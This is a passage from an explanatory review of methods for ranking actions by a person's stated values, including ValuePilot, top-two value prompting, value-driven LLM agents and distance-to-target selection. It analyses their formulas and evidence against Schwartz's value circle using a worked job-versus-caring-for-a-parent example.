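*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most elaborate of these systems. It ranks everyday actions, mostly at home, by six values: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. GPT-4 wrote scenarios with possible actions and scored each action on each value, from −1 for strong contradiction to 1 for strong alignment. Four reviewers removed implausible material, leaving about 12,000 scenarios and 100,000 actions. Luo and colleagues used these to train a much smaller model, which scores new actions and the scenario as a whole. Its scores for new scenarios were off by 0.19 on average.

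The person rates the importance of each value from 0 to 1. If *p* is this rating and *s* is an action's score on the same value, the ranking takes five steps:

1. Sharpen the rating: *p*′ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*p* − 0.5))). Ratings of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.27 and 0.73.
2. Compare the size of the action's score with the sharpened rating: *d* = 1 − | |*s*| − *p*′ |. The result is highest when the two are equal.
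3. Blend this match with the score itself: *r* = 0.3*d* + 0.7*s*.
4. Allow for the scenario. The system applies steps 2 and 3 to the scenario's own score on the value and calls the result *r*ₛ. It then multiplies the action's *r* by 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−|*r*ₛ|)), so that values central to the scenario count for more.
5. Compare the actions in pairs and combine the results.

Luo and colleagues sharpen the ratings because people tend to avoid extreme answers even when their preferences are strong. But the sharpening curve flattens at both ends. If someone rates intimacy 1.0 and curiosity 0.8, the sharpened ratings are 0.99 and 0.95, so a clear priority almost disappears. The scenario adjustment is mild because its multiplier always lies between 0.5 and 0.73. Even a value that has nothing to do with the scenario keeps at least two thirds of the influence of a central one.

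The fifth step uses PROMETHEE, which Brans and Vincke published in 1985. Like ELECTRE, it is an outranking method, which compares actions in pairs. In ValuePilot, the preference for action *a* over action *b* on one value is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r* of *a* − *r* of *b*)))

This equals 0.5 if the two are equal and approaches 1 as *a*'s lead grows. The system multiplies each preference by *p*′ and adds up the products over all the values. An action's net flow is the average preference for it over the other actions, minus the average preference for the others over it. The action with the highest net flow ranks first. Since every action gets a single number, the ranking can't contain a cycle.

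### Is the outranking step different from a weighted sum?

The pairwise comparisons look nothing like a weighted sum, but in ValuePilot they produce nearly the same ranking as one. Luo and colleagues don't mention this, but it follows from their equations. On one value, the preference for *a* over *b* minus the preference for *b* over *a* is

tanh((*r* of *a* − *r* of *b*) ÷ 2)

The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. If it were straight everywhere, an action's net flow would be proportional to its weighted sum minus the average for all actions, so the two methods would always agree. In ValuePilot, two actions can differ by at most about 1.02 on any value after step 4. Over that range, the curve stays within 8% of a straight line.

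A steeper curve would make a real difference. Suppose we skip the first four steps and apply the fifth to the running example's weights and scores.

| Curve | Ranking |
|---|---|
| As in ValuePilot | A, C, D, B |
| Ten times as steep | D, A, C, B |
| Ten times as steep, with B no longer available | A, C, D |
| A step, so that any lead counts in full | All four tie |

The first row is the same as the weighted sum's ranking. On the steeper curve, every lead of 0.4 or more counts almost in full, and each side of the conflict has half the total weight, so most of the comparisons nearly cancel out. The exception is the comparison between B and D, where B's lead of 0.1 on benevolence counts less than half as much as a full lead, while D's lead of 0.4 on self-direction counts almost in full. D therefore wins for the same reason as it did under strict priority with a tolerance.

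The third row shows the drawback of the steep version. D ranks first because of its comparison with B, which ranks last. If B (staying with no further contact with the employer) stops being an option, D falls from first to last, although nothing about D, A or C has changed. The steep version therefore violates Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### A term that goes easy on violations

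Luo and colleagues also don't mention a consequence of step 2, which uses the size of an action's score and ignores its sign. For a value the person rates at the top of the scale, *p*′ is almost 1, so *d* is almost equal to |*s*|. An action that fully promotes the value then gets *r* = 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0, while one that fully violates it gets *r* = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

Violating the person's most important value therefore counts only 40% as much as promoting it to the same degree. This is the reverse of the soft thresholds in the previous section, which penalise harm more than they reward benefit. For values with a rating near zero, violations count more than promotions, but those values have almost no weight.

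Sharpening has a large effect on the running example. Suppose the person rates the four values 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, in proportion to the original weights. Sharpening changes these ratings to 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. If the scenario adjustment is the same for all four values, the weighted totals are as follows.

| Action | Using the action scores alone | Using the blend from step 3 |
|---|---|---|
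| A: take the job now | 0.42 (third) | 0.67 (second) |
| B: decline and stay | 0.22 (last) | 0.65 (third) |
| C: ask for a later start | 0.47 (first) | 0.61 (last) |
| D: decline, ask again next year | 0.46 (second) | 0.73 (first) |

The full outranking calculation gives the same order in each column. C drops from first to last, although it is the only action that violates none of the values. This happens because the blend reduces the harm to important values counted against the other actions, which doesn't help C because it does no such harm.

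### How well ValuePilot matched people's rankings

Luo and colleagues tested ValuePilot on 40 people, who rated the six values and then ranked the four to six possible actions in each of 11 scenarios. The researchers gave the same ratings to ValuePilot and several large language models and compared the resulting rankings with the participants' own.

The main similarity measure compares the top action in each list, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and averages the share of actions that both lists contain at each step. It penalises mistakes near the top of a list more than mistakes near the bottom. But scores are high overall, because the longer parts of any two lists must overlap. For lists of these lengths, a random order would score about 60%.

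| Method | Similarity | First choice matched |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 73.16% | 46.14% |
| GPT-5 | 69.23% | 38.01% |
| ValuePilot without the match from step 2 | 68.93% | 43.45% |
| ValuePilot without the person's preferences | 61.07% | 31.82% |
| Random order (calculated) | about 60% | about 21% |

The fourth row is the most informative. Without the person's preferences, the ranking was barely closer to the person's own than a random one, so the value ratings clearly carried useful information. The advantage over GPT-5 is less certain, because both first-choice scores have a margin of about four points. The researchers describe the gap of 8.13 percentage points between them as a relative improvement of 8.13%, but the relative improvement is about 21%.

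The study had only 40 participants, more than half of them students, so the results may not hold for other groups. The instructions also asked participants to let their stated values guide their rankings, and people who choose without such a reminder may follow their values less closely.

The match from step 2 raised similarity by about four points, even though it is lenient towards violations. This may be because most of the actions in the scenarios are harmless, such as making a hot drink for a tired husband or suggesting a walk in the park. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the match handles actions like leaving a parent without help. Luo and colleagues also chose the 0.3 in step 3 partly because it best matched human choices in their experiments. If they tuned it on the same 40 people, the results somewhat overstate how well the method works.

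They also replaced PROMETHEE with other standard methods. The analytic hierarchy process, which usually ends in a weighted sum, reached 72.9%, almost the same as PROMETHEE. Multi-attribute utility theory, also usually a weighted sum, reached 67.08%. With the same inputs, its ranking should have been nearly identical to PROMETHEE's, so the gap probably comes from how the researchers set it up, for instance from rescaled scores, and isn't good evidence that pairwise comparison is better than addition.

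### Keeping only the two most relevant values

ValuePilot uses every value in its calculation, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh use only the two with the highest product of relevance and centred score. They define these two values in the prompt and instruct the model to make its recommendation consistent with them. They also list up to two values that are relevant to the question but of below-average importance to the user, and instruct the model to give these lower priority.

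The researchers tested the prompt with 152 real value profiles, chosen to be as different as possible, and a set of invented dilemmas. One language model wrote the advice, and another rated how strongly the advice expressed each relevant value. The researchers then correlated these ratings with the user's profile.

| Information in the prompt | Average correlation with the profile |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 |
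| Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation | 0.133 |
| The full profile of nineteen values | 0.292 |
| The two selected values and the lower priorities | 0.372 |

The full-profile prompt sorted all nineteen values into five bands, from "strongly prioritizes" to "much lower priority". This gave the model more information about the user, but it followed the user's priorities less closely. Demographic information helped very little. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model, showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.354 for the selected values and 0.214 for the full profile.

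The advantage over the full profile seems to come from also telling the model what to sacrifice, not just from picking the top two values. This makes sense for a dilemma, where most people would want both values if they could have them. In a separate test, removing the lower priorities from the prompt cut the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, about the level of the full profile. Naming only the two values to pursue still worked much better than giving no information about the user.

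Human readers noticed only a small change. In a study with 51 participants, ratings of the selected values averaged 4.62 on a six-point scale when the prompt named them, compared with 4.44 when the model had no information about the user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report the difference as 0.19. Ratings of the other values barely changed.

The system steers advice and does not rank actions, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that they are not trying to predict what users will choose. But the selection step is easy to adapt. In the running example, all four values are relevant, and benevolence and self-direction have the highest centred weights. Adding up the scores on these two values alone, with their original weights of 0.4 and 0.3, gives these totals:

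- D: 0.22
- C: 0.17
- B: 0.14
- A: 0.06

With the original weights, D wins and A falls from first to last because its perfect score on achievement no longer counts. If the two selected values count equally, as they appear to in the prompt, C and D tie.

Keeping only the top two values makes a decision easier to explain, since a user can check two reasons more easily than nineteen. But it creates a sharp boundary between the second value and the third. If their questionnaire scores are almost equal, a single answer can swap them, and the value that drops to third loses all its influence. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose the number two because another of their methods, which changes the model's internal activity directly, worked less well with more values, not because of a finding from psychology.

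Read literally, the formula also ranks an irrelevant value above a relevant one of below-average importance, because the irrelevant value's product is zero and the other's is negative. If a question concerns only achievement and security, and the user rates both below average, the formula will select two values that have nothing to do with the question. A builder should remove irrelevant values before choosing the top two.

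### Leaving the trade-off to a language model

A prompt that describes the user's values doesn't specify a rule for ranking actions. The model has to combine the values in some way, and nobody knows in advance whether it will weigh them against each other or follow only the strongest.

In a small case study in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to play an IT professional who has just finished a long day of debugging. The character could go to the gym, have a late meal, go home to sleep or meet friends at a bar. The prompt set self-direction at 0.9 and varied hedonism from 0.2 to 0.6. In 100 trials, the model chose the gym almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and 93% of the time when it was 0.6.

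The researchers conclude that the model relies too heavily on the dominant value, since even independent people often prefer to rest after an exhausting day. They call the study preliminary, and the result has other possible explanations. For example, the character had been sitting all day and had eaten chips and a heavy burger, which is a reason to exercise whatever one's values. They also report no human answers to the same question.

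Strict priority and a weighted sum would both pick the gym every time, so the repeated choice doesn't show which rule the model used. Under a weighted sum, a higher weight for hedonism would change nothing until another option's total overtook the gym's. To tell the two rules apart, one could make the gym only slightly better than sleep for self-direction and much worse for hedonism. Strict priority would still choose the gym, while a weighted sum probably wouldn't.

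Larger simulations give better evidence that prompting exaggerates values. Zhang and colleagues had language models imitate real users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare, and estimated the values the imitations expressed. When the models answered without extra reasoning about values, the spread of values across the simulated users averaged 107% of the real spread. It fell to 59% after four rounds of such reasoning and 51% after eight. The average positions also moved towards the extremes on most values. For security, conformity and tradition, however, the simulated users still varied more than the real ones.

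One proposed solution separates suggesting actions from choosing among them. A language model trained on real behaviour suggests several actions that might suit the person and the situation. A second model, the verifier, scores how well each action fits the person's values in that context, and the system picks the action with the highest score. The verifier was trained on records of what people actually did, so that its scores wouldn't reflect the language model's assumptions about how, say, a hedonist behaves.

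The full system chose the right type of place for a user's next visit 32% of the time, compared with 23% for the trained language model alone and 5% or less for the prompted models. The full system also kept the overall spread of values within about 1% of the real one. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and prompted models with more reasoning were slightly better at predicting whether a review would be positive or negative.

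A learned verifier can represent preferences that fixed weights can't, such as caring more about pleasure after a tiring day. But it learns from what people did, which may differ from what they would endorse. Someone who keeps working late despite ranking family above work would get a system that recommends working late. They also couldn't correct it by changing one weight, as they could with a weighted sum.

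### Choosing the closest match

The remaining method treats the profile as a target. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe a system that chooses between possible responses to a question. The user's target gives a desired level from 0 to 1 for each attribute, such as care, fairness or loyalty. A language model scores all the responses on one attribute at a time, guided by five similar examples that already have scores. The system then chooses the response with the smallest distance from the target:

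distance = √(sum over all attributes of (score − target)²)

The scores don't depend on the target, so the system can store them and apply a new target without consulting the language model again.

The method picked the correct response 58% to 68% of the time, compared with 52% to 57% for the same models using a prompt that described the target. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers defined the correct response as the one whose human labels were closest to the target, so the test measures how well the model scores responses. It provides no evidence that people prefer the closest response.

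Choosing the action closest to a target can give a different result from maximising, because a score above the target counts against an action as much as a score below it. Suppose the target levels are the weights from the running example: 0.4 for benevolence, 0.3 for self-direction, 0.2 for achievement and 0.1 for security. C is the closest action, at a distance of 0.20, followed by D at 0.82, B at 1.31 and A at 1.49.

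An action that scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the four values is far better than C on every one. But each score is 0.5 above its target, so the action's distance is 1.00 and it ranks behind both C and D. Ranking by distance therefore violates Arrow's weak Pareto condition, under which an action that is better on every value must rank higher.

Expanding the square shows how the method relates to a weighted sum. The closest action is the one with the highest value of

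(sum of target × score) − ½ × (sum of score²)

The first part is a weighted sum with the targets as weights. The second part penalises strong effects, whether helpful or harmful. A has the highest weighted sum in the running example but comes last here because two of its scores are 1.0.

Low targets can also lead to harmful choices. In the dataset of moral judgements that Adams and colleagues use, 0 means that a response goes against a moral principle, 0.5 means that it is neutral or unrelated, and 1 means that it supports the principle. With a target of 0 for care, the system therefore favours the least caring response available. If a builder converts low importance into a low target, someone who gives security little importance will get actions that endanger it. Centred weights can reward harm in a similar way.

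Closeness works well for attributes that people want in moderation. Adams and colleagues also tested their method on the length and complexity of answers, where more is not always better. The same may be true of some values, since a person can want a little excitement but not a lot. The system should also let the user decide how much each attribute matters. Adams and colleagues count all attributes equally and leave weighting them to future work.

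For values that people generally want more of, a simple change is to count only shortfalls. An action above the target on every value then has a distance of zero, so the new action in the example ranks first, ahead of C at 0.20 and D at 0.71. The targets now work like the sufficiency levels in the previous section, except that a large shortfall on one value counts more than several small ones. The person has to supply both targets and levels directly, because the value profile doesn't contain them.

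## How should values on opposite sides of the circle be combined?

Benevolence and achievement lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, as do self-direction and security. A builder could use this in a ranking rule, for example by taking points off an action for benevolence whenever it promotes achievement. Whether that makes sense depends on what the opposition means, and it could mean three things:

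- People who rank one value high tend to rank its opposite low.
- Each person's own priorities follow the circle.
- An action that serves one value harms its opposite.

Only the claim about actions would justify changing an action's score, and it has the weakest support.

### Differences between people

If people who cared a lot about one value cared little about its opposite, ratings of the two would correlate negatively. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, calculated the correlations between the 45 pairs of the ten original values in six samples and found that most were positive.

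| Sample | People | Positive correlations | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| British psychology students | 327 | 100% | 0.05 |
| British students of various subjects | 69 | 89% | −0.16 |
| British residents | 2,261 | 96% | −0.03 |
| Adults in the United States | 151 | 76% | −0.24 |
| Students in Iran | 75 | 89% | −0.33 |
| Adults in 29 European countries | 54,673 | 98% | −0.04 |

The values still formed the expected circle in every sample, because the circle requires only that opposites have lower correlations than neighbours. In raw ratings, someone who cares more than most people about benevolence may well care more than most about achievement too.

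Some of the opposition between values in centred profiles comes from the centring itself. A person's centred scores always add up to zero, so a high score on one value requires lower scores elsewhere. With ten values that vary equally, this alone makes the average correlation between values −1/9, or about −0.11. In all six samples, a perfect circle also fitted the centred ratings better than the raw ones.

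Whether to remove a person's average rating depends on what it measures. Many researchers treat it as a habit of agreeing with any questionnaire item. Borg and Bardi think it also shows how far values guide a person's life. In the European sample, people with higher average ratings reported a stronger sense of direction (a correlation of 0.22) and felt more positive about themselves (0.24). A habit of agreeing could produce these correlations too, since people who have it may also agree with flattering statements about themselves. But if the average even partly reflects how far values guide a person's life, some people do care a great deal about two opposing values.

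### One person's priorities

Borg and Bardi used an unfolding model, which places people and values as points on the same map, to see whether the circle also holds within individuals. The model subtracts each rating from the highest possible rating to get a distance. On a scale from 1 to 6, a value rated 6 should be at distance 0 from the person and a value rated 2 at distance 4. A program then moves the points until the distances on the map match these numbers as closely as possible.

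The method does not force the values into a circle, so a circle in the results is evidence that the values are structured that way. Borg and Bardi contrast this method with approaches that test whether individuals fit into the circle, such as Gollan and Witte's 2014 study of individual value profiles.

Borg and Bardi had already applied the model, in earlier work with Schwartz, to centred ratings from the first five samples in the table. In each sample, the values formed a circle on a flat map, with the people scattered inside it. With raw ratings, the map needed a third dimension. The values still lay almost entirely in one plane, with an average of only 3.5% of their spread unexplained, and were largely in the predicted order. The third dimension mostly reflected people's average ratings. The higher someone's average, the closer they were to the plane, and so to all the values.

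This is good evidence that individual priorities tend to follow the circle. However, the model uses one set of value points for everyone in a sample, so it shows how well individuals fit a common circle and does not draw a separate circle for each person.

The map also allows for people who rank two opposites equally. Someone at the centre of the circle, for example, is equally far from every value. But a perfect circle can't represent a person who prizes benevolence and achievement and cares little about anything else, though such people may exist. The squared distances from a person to two opposite points on a circle add up to the same total for every pair of opposites, so if benevolence and achievement are both close, self-direction and security can't both be far away.

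Reaction times provide another kind of evidence. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values*, asked people to rate the importance of values in pairs. In the first of three experiments, people rated the second value faster if it was compatible with the first or opposed to it than if the two were unrelated. This suggests that people connect opposing values in memory, but it doesn't show that they rate one of them low.

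### Do users' weights follow the circle?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people set weights for their feeds in line with the circle. They took the 47 participants who could move all nineteen sliders and multiplied the weights of each pair of values. The product is positive if the person turned both values up or both down, and negative if they turned one up and the other down. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these products and a measure they call distance:

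*d* = 1 − 2θ ÷ θₘₐₓ

Here θ is the angle between two values on the circle, and θₘₐₓ is the largest possible angle. The average correlation was −0.15 and statistically significant. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that users tended to weight compatible values higher and values in tension lower.

The correlation's sign doesn't fit this conclusion. According to the formula, *d* approaches 1 for close neighbours and equals −1 for opposites. If users followed the circle, the products would be positive where *d* is high and negative where it is low, so the correlation should be positive. Taken literally, a correlation of −0.15 means users were slightly more likely to move opposite values in the same direction than neighbouring ones.

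Most likely, the printed formula doesn't match the calculation the researchers ran. If they used the plain angle, which grows as values move apart, their interpretation of a negative correlation would be correct. Rerunning the analysis would show whether this explanation is right.

Under either reading, the relationship is weak. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the products, so a system that turned achievement down whenever a user turned benevolence up would often go against what the user wanted. Independent sliders let a user turn up both. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe an imaginary user, Jeanne, who turns up caring and similar values but also wants more achievement, because she likes to hear about her colleagues' successes.

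### Does serving one value harm its opposite?

According to Schwartz's theory, a single act can promote neighbouring values but can't promote opposing ones at the same time. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019), which Schwartz co-wrote, includes this claim. If this were strictly true, asking for a later start (C) could not score 0.2 on both benevolence and achievement.

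Much of the evidence is about how often people with different values do certain things. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017) asked 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States to report their values and to rate their own and a partner's behaviour. Skimina and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that values on one side of the circle promote a behaviour and values on the other side inhibit it.

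A value can inhibit a behaviour without being harmed by it. Suppose people who prize achievement look after sick relatives less often than others do, perhaps because they prefer to spend the time at work. It doesn't follow that looking after a relative sets back anyone's career, or that an action should lose points for achievement because it is kind. Schwartz and colleagues studied a trade-off that people make when they choose, and a ranking rule already represents it through the person's weights.

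The choice of behaviours can also exaggerate the opposition. Skimina and colleagues point out that studies of this kind usually start with behaviours that researchers expect to express mainly one value, such as working extra hard to impress a boss. These studies tend to leave out behaviours that serve several values.

Even when researchers include such behaviours, correlations can fail to show their link to values. Lönnqvist and colleagues call a behaviour value-ambivalent if some people do it for values on one side of the circle and others for values on the opposite side. For example, one person might work overtime to get promoted and another to pay for a parent's care. Across the group, the two motives cancel out, and overtime seems unrelated to either value.

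To get closer to single actions, Skimina and colleagues asked 374 people, seven times a day for a week, what they had been doing in the previous 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them during that time. The researchers call these momentary priorities *value states* and a person's general priorities *value traits*.

*Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* used this kind of sampling to test whether the circle comes from conflicts that people experience as they act. Its data cover 13,873 acts by 374 people. The momentary priorities formed the circle when people had chosen what to do, but not when they hadn't.

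The result supports a tendency in chosen actions, which are the kind a person would want to rank. However, participants reported which values mattered to them during an act, not what the act achieved. Someone visiting a parent may not be thinking about work, so their report wouldn't show whether the visit harms their career. A circular pattern over thousands of acts also doesn't rule out exceptions.

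The feeds provide a rough comparison. When users ranked posts by their own weights, values in the self-transcendence group rose in prominence by an average of 4.47 points out of a possible 42.4. Self-enhancement, on the other side of the circle, also rose, by 1.27 points. The posts at the top expressed more values of every kind. But the labels didn't record opposition, so a conflict between the two groups could have gone unnoticed.

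Zhang and colleagues tested which values language models favour by taking 12 conflicting pairs from the circle and writing three dilemmas for each pair. This is a sensible way to make a model choose, but the researchers wrote the conflict into each situation. A ranking system has to find out whether a real action involves such a conflict.

### Subtracting one opposite from the other

A builder could treat opposite values as two ends of a single scale. Each pair then becomes one number, which is the difference between the two weights in the profile and the difference between the two scores in the score table. In the running example, the weight for benevolence minus achievement is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the weight for self-direction minus security is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

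| Action | Benevolence − achievement | Self-direction − security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: decline, ask again next year | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.08 |
| C: ask for a later start | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| B: decline and stay | 1.3 | −1.2 | 0.02 |
| A: take the job now | −1.6 | 1.2 | −0.08 |

Taking the job now (A) falls from first place to last. It already loses points for harming benevolence, and the subtraction also penalises it for serving achievement. C serves benevolence and achievement equally, so it gets no points for either.

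An action with a perfect score of 1 on all four values would total 0 and rank below D, C and B. The rule would give the same total and rank to an action that scored −1 on all four.

A little algebra shows where the trouble comes from. For one pair of opposites, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and scores *s*₁ and *s*₂:

(*w*₁ − *w*₂) × (*s*₁ − *s*₂) = (*w*₁ − *w*₂) × *s*₁ + (*w*₂ − *w*₁) × *s*₂

The right-hand side is an ordinary weighted sum in which the less important value has a negative weight. This person gives achievement a weight of 0.2, but the subtraction turns it into −0.2, as if they wanted to fail. Centred weights caused the same problem earlier.

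A longer list of values creates another difficulty because a value no longer has a single opposite. In Zhang and colleagues' 12 pairs, benevolence conflicts with power and achievement, and self-direction conflicts with security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism conflicts only with conformity and tradition, since the researchers consider its position on the circle unusual. Adding up the differences over all 12 pairs would count self-direction three times and security twice, regardless of the person's priorities.

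Given the evidence, a builder should score opposing values separately, like any others. If taking the job harms the parent, that harm will lower the job's benevolence score, just as harm to a value elsewhere on the circle would lower the score for that value. If an action harms neither of two opposing values, there is no reason to subtract a penalty for conflict between them.

The circle can still help check the labels. Actions that strongly promote two opposite values are probably uncommon, so when a model scores an action high on both, the scores are worth checking with the user.

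### Counting one conflict twice

A milder version of the subtraction takes off only part of the opposite. Suppose the builder reduces each weight by a fixed share of the opposite value's weight and leaves the action scores alone. In the running example, the share determines the first choice:

| Share of the opposite's weight subtracted | First choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 1/7 | A: take the job now |
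| Between 1/7 and 1/3 | C: ask for a later start |
| More than 1/3 | D: decline, ask again next year |

With a share of one fifth, the weights become 0.36 for benevolence, 0.28 for self-direction, 0.12 for achievement and 0.04 for security. C comes first at 0.184, and A and D tie at 0.176.

Now suppose the labelling model makes a similar adjustment. Its training data included descriptions of Schwartz's circle, so it treats kind actions as bad for careers and lowers each score by a fifth of the opposite value's score. The conflict is then counted twice, once in the profile and once in the labels, and D ranks first at 0.160, ahead of C at 0.157. In general, subtracting a share *k* in both places gives the same ranking as subtracting 2*k* ÷ (1 + *k*²) in one, so subtracting 20% in both is equivalent to subtracting about 38% in one.

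A labelling model can distort a ranking even if the builder subtracts nothing. If it treats C's benefit to the parent as necessarily harmful to work, it might score C at −0.2 on achievement instead of 0.2. C's weighted sum then drops from 0.22 to 0.14, and C falls from second place to third.

A builder can test for this with invented actions that clearly serve two opposing values, such as a nurse studying for a promotion that will also let her treat patients better. If the labeller rarely scores both values as positive, it is probably basing its scores on the theory instead of the description. It might help to instruct the labeller to judge each value only by what the action does, or to score each value in a separate prompt, although with separate prompts it could not compare related values.

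People's own value ratings can also reflect the conflict between opposing values. Someone may rate achievement low because past success at work took time away from their family. The ranking then counts the lost family time twice, through the low weight for achievement and through the negative benevolence score of an action that favors work over family.

Suppose this person would have given achievement a weight of 0.3, with the other weights unchanged, if work had never got in the way of family. A's total then rises from 0.24 to 0.34 and C's from 0.22 to 0.24, so A's lead grows from 0.02 to 0.10.

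Swing questions reduce this risk because they ask how much the person would like to improve one value while everything else stays as it is. The PVQ-RR doesn't ask people to set side effects aside, so their answers may reflect those effects.

### Counting neighbours twice

Neighbouring values can cause the opposite problem, because one benefit can be counted several times. Suppose the builder replaces benevolence with caring and dependability. Visiting a parent serves both, so the labeller gives each the old benevolence score. If each also keeps benevolence's full weight of 0.4, the totals are 0.48 for D, 0.42 for B, 0.30 for C and 0 for A. The person's values haven't changed, but A has dropped from first to last because the list now has two values that cover looking after a parent.

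Splitting the weight so that each of the two values gets 0.2 restores the original totals. This is easy when the builder knows which value the two came from. It is harder with questionnaire results, because people rate all nineteen values separately and the ratings don't show how much two values overlap.

The nineteen values are divided unevenly among the groups, which distorts weights as it did the voting rules. Self-transcendence has five values and self-enhancement has three, not counting values on the borders between groups. A person who gave every value the same weight would therefore seem to favour other people's welfare over their own success.

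One way to correct this is to average a person's ratings within each of the four groups, set the group weights from these averages, and divide each group's weight among its values. But this assumes that the four groups deserve equal standing before the person has expressed any preference, which is also a choice. Someone may care about nature and justice separately and want both to count in full. The builder should reduce the weights only where two values would give the person the same reason for an action.

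### When two opposites matter equally

Some people put both benevolence and achievement at the top. Suppose such a person gives each a weight of 0.4, and self-direction and security 0.1 each. The basic rules give very different results for this person.

| Action | Benevolence | Achievement | Sum of the two | Weighted sum of all four values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the job now | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
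| C: ask for a later start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| D: decline, ask again next year | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| B: decline and stay | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

A weighted sum gives A, C and D the same score, 0.4, on the two values this person cares about most, even though A badly violates benevolence, D moderately violates achievement, and C violates neither. Self-direction and security then decide the ranking, although together they have only a fifth of the weight. A person who finds it painful to betray either of their main values would probably not accept this.

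Under strict priority, the ranking is B, D, C, A if benevolence comes first and the reverse order if achievement does. A change in a single questionnaire answer could therefore flip the whole ranking.

Putting both values on the same level and adding their scores avoids this, but A, C and D then tie, and the next value on the list breaks the tie. A wins if that value is self-direction, and D wins if it is security. The compromise, C, does not come first in any of these cases.

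A floor protects both values at once. With a floor of −0.5 on benevolence and achievement only, A is excluded and C has the highest weighted sum of the remaining actions. With a floor of −0.2, only C passes. The person has to say how badly an action may violate each value, but not which value matters more.

Floors on two opposing values should usually be zero or lower. If Schwartz is right that an action can't promote both, positive floors on both would exclude every action. Even if he is wrong, few actions will pass. In the example, C passes when both floors are 0.2, but no action passes when both are 0.3.

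Subtracting opposites gives every action a total of 0 here, because the two weights of 0.4 cancel out and so do the two weights of 0.1. The rule therefore cannot rank the actions, and a person devoted to both family and career gets the same result as one who cares about neither.

Skimina and colleagues distinguish value traits from value states, which suggests another way to serve people who hold opposing values. Such a person can act on each value at a different time, for example by working hard one month and looking after family the next, so no single action has to serve both.

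A system that helps with many decisions could keep a running total of the scores on each value and apply the floor to the total. Suppose the floor is −1 and the person's last two choices favoured work, scoring −0.3 and −0.2 on benevolence. Taking the job, which scores −0.6, would bring the total to −1.1, so the system would rule it out. If the last two choices had favoured the family instead, the system would allow it.

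## How should an action that promotes one value and violates another be judged?

Suppose someone who values benevolence and achievement equally misses a close friend's wedding to finish a project. This choice scores 0.8 on achievement and −0.8 on benevolence. Spending the day tidying the garage would score 0 on both. A weighted sum gives both choices 0, even though the first promotes one value and violates the other, while the second affects neither.

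The difference disappears because the sum subtracts harm from benefit. A system can preserve it by calculating two totals for each action. The promotion total adds up the weighted scores on the values the action promotes, and the violation total adds up the weighted sizes of the scores on the values it violates. Subtracting the violation total from the promotion total gives the ordinary weighted sum.

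| Action | Promotion total | Violation total | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the job now | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| C: ask for a later start | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| D: decline, ask again next year | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| B: decline and stay | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

A and C have almost the same weighted sum, but A promotes the person's values more than twice as much as C does and also violates some of them, while C violates none. B has a lower promotion total than A and a slightly higher violation total, which is surprising because B keeps the person at their parent's side. B's harm is to the person's own independence and career.

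Benefit and harm can also cancel out within a single value, as when someone moves away from a sick parent but sends money home. To keep both effects visible, the labelling model would have to return separate numbers for help and harm for each value.

### Counting violations more heavily

Some people would want a violation to count for more than an equal promotion. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the violation total by a number *m* before subtracting it:

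total of *a* = promotion total of *a* − *m* × violation total of *a*

With *m* = 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. ValuePilot's formula works in the opposite direction, because it counts violating a person's top value only 40% as much as promoting it.

In the running example, A's total is 0.50 − 0.26*m*, while C stays at 0.22 because it violates nothing. A falls below C once *m* exceeds 0.28 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.08, so weighting violations 8% more heavily than promotions changes the first choice from A to C. A also falls below D once *m* exceeds about 1.29. At *m* = 2, the totals are 0.22 for C, 0.08 for D, −0.02 for A and −0.18 for B. Raising *m* further never changes this order, so a person who wants violations to count clearly more doesn't have to choose an exact figure.

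D can't come first at any value of the multiplier *m*, because it beats A only if *m* is above 1.29 and beats C only if *m* is below 0.83.

With a multiplier, unlike with an ordinary weighted sum, the result depends on where zero is, because zero separates promotion from violation. So far, zero has meant that an action neither helps nor harms a value. A labelling model could instead measure every action against what the person has now. The table shows the order of the actions at *m* = 2 for three zero points.

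| Zero point | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Neither helps nor harms the value | C, D, A, B |
| The scores of declining and staying (B) | D, B, C, A |
| The scores of taking the job (A) | A, C, D, B |

With the second zero point, any action that provides less benevolence than staying, including C, counts as a violation. The third zero point might apply to someone who has already accepted the job and is having second thoughts. The weights and the differences between the actions are the same in every row.

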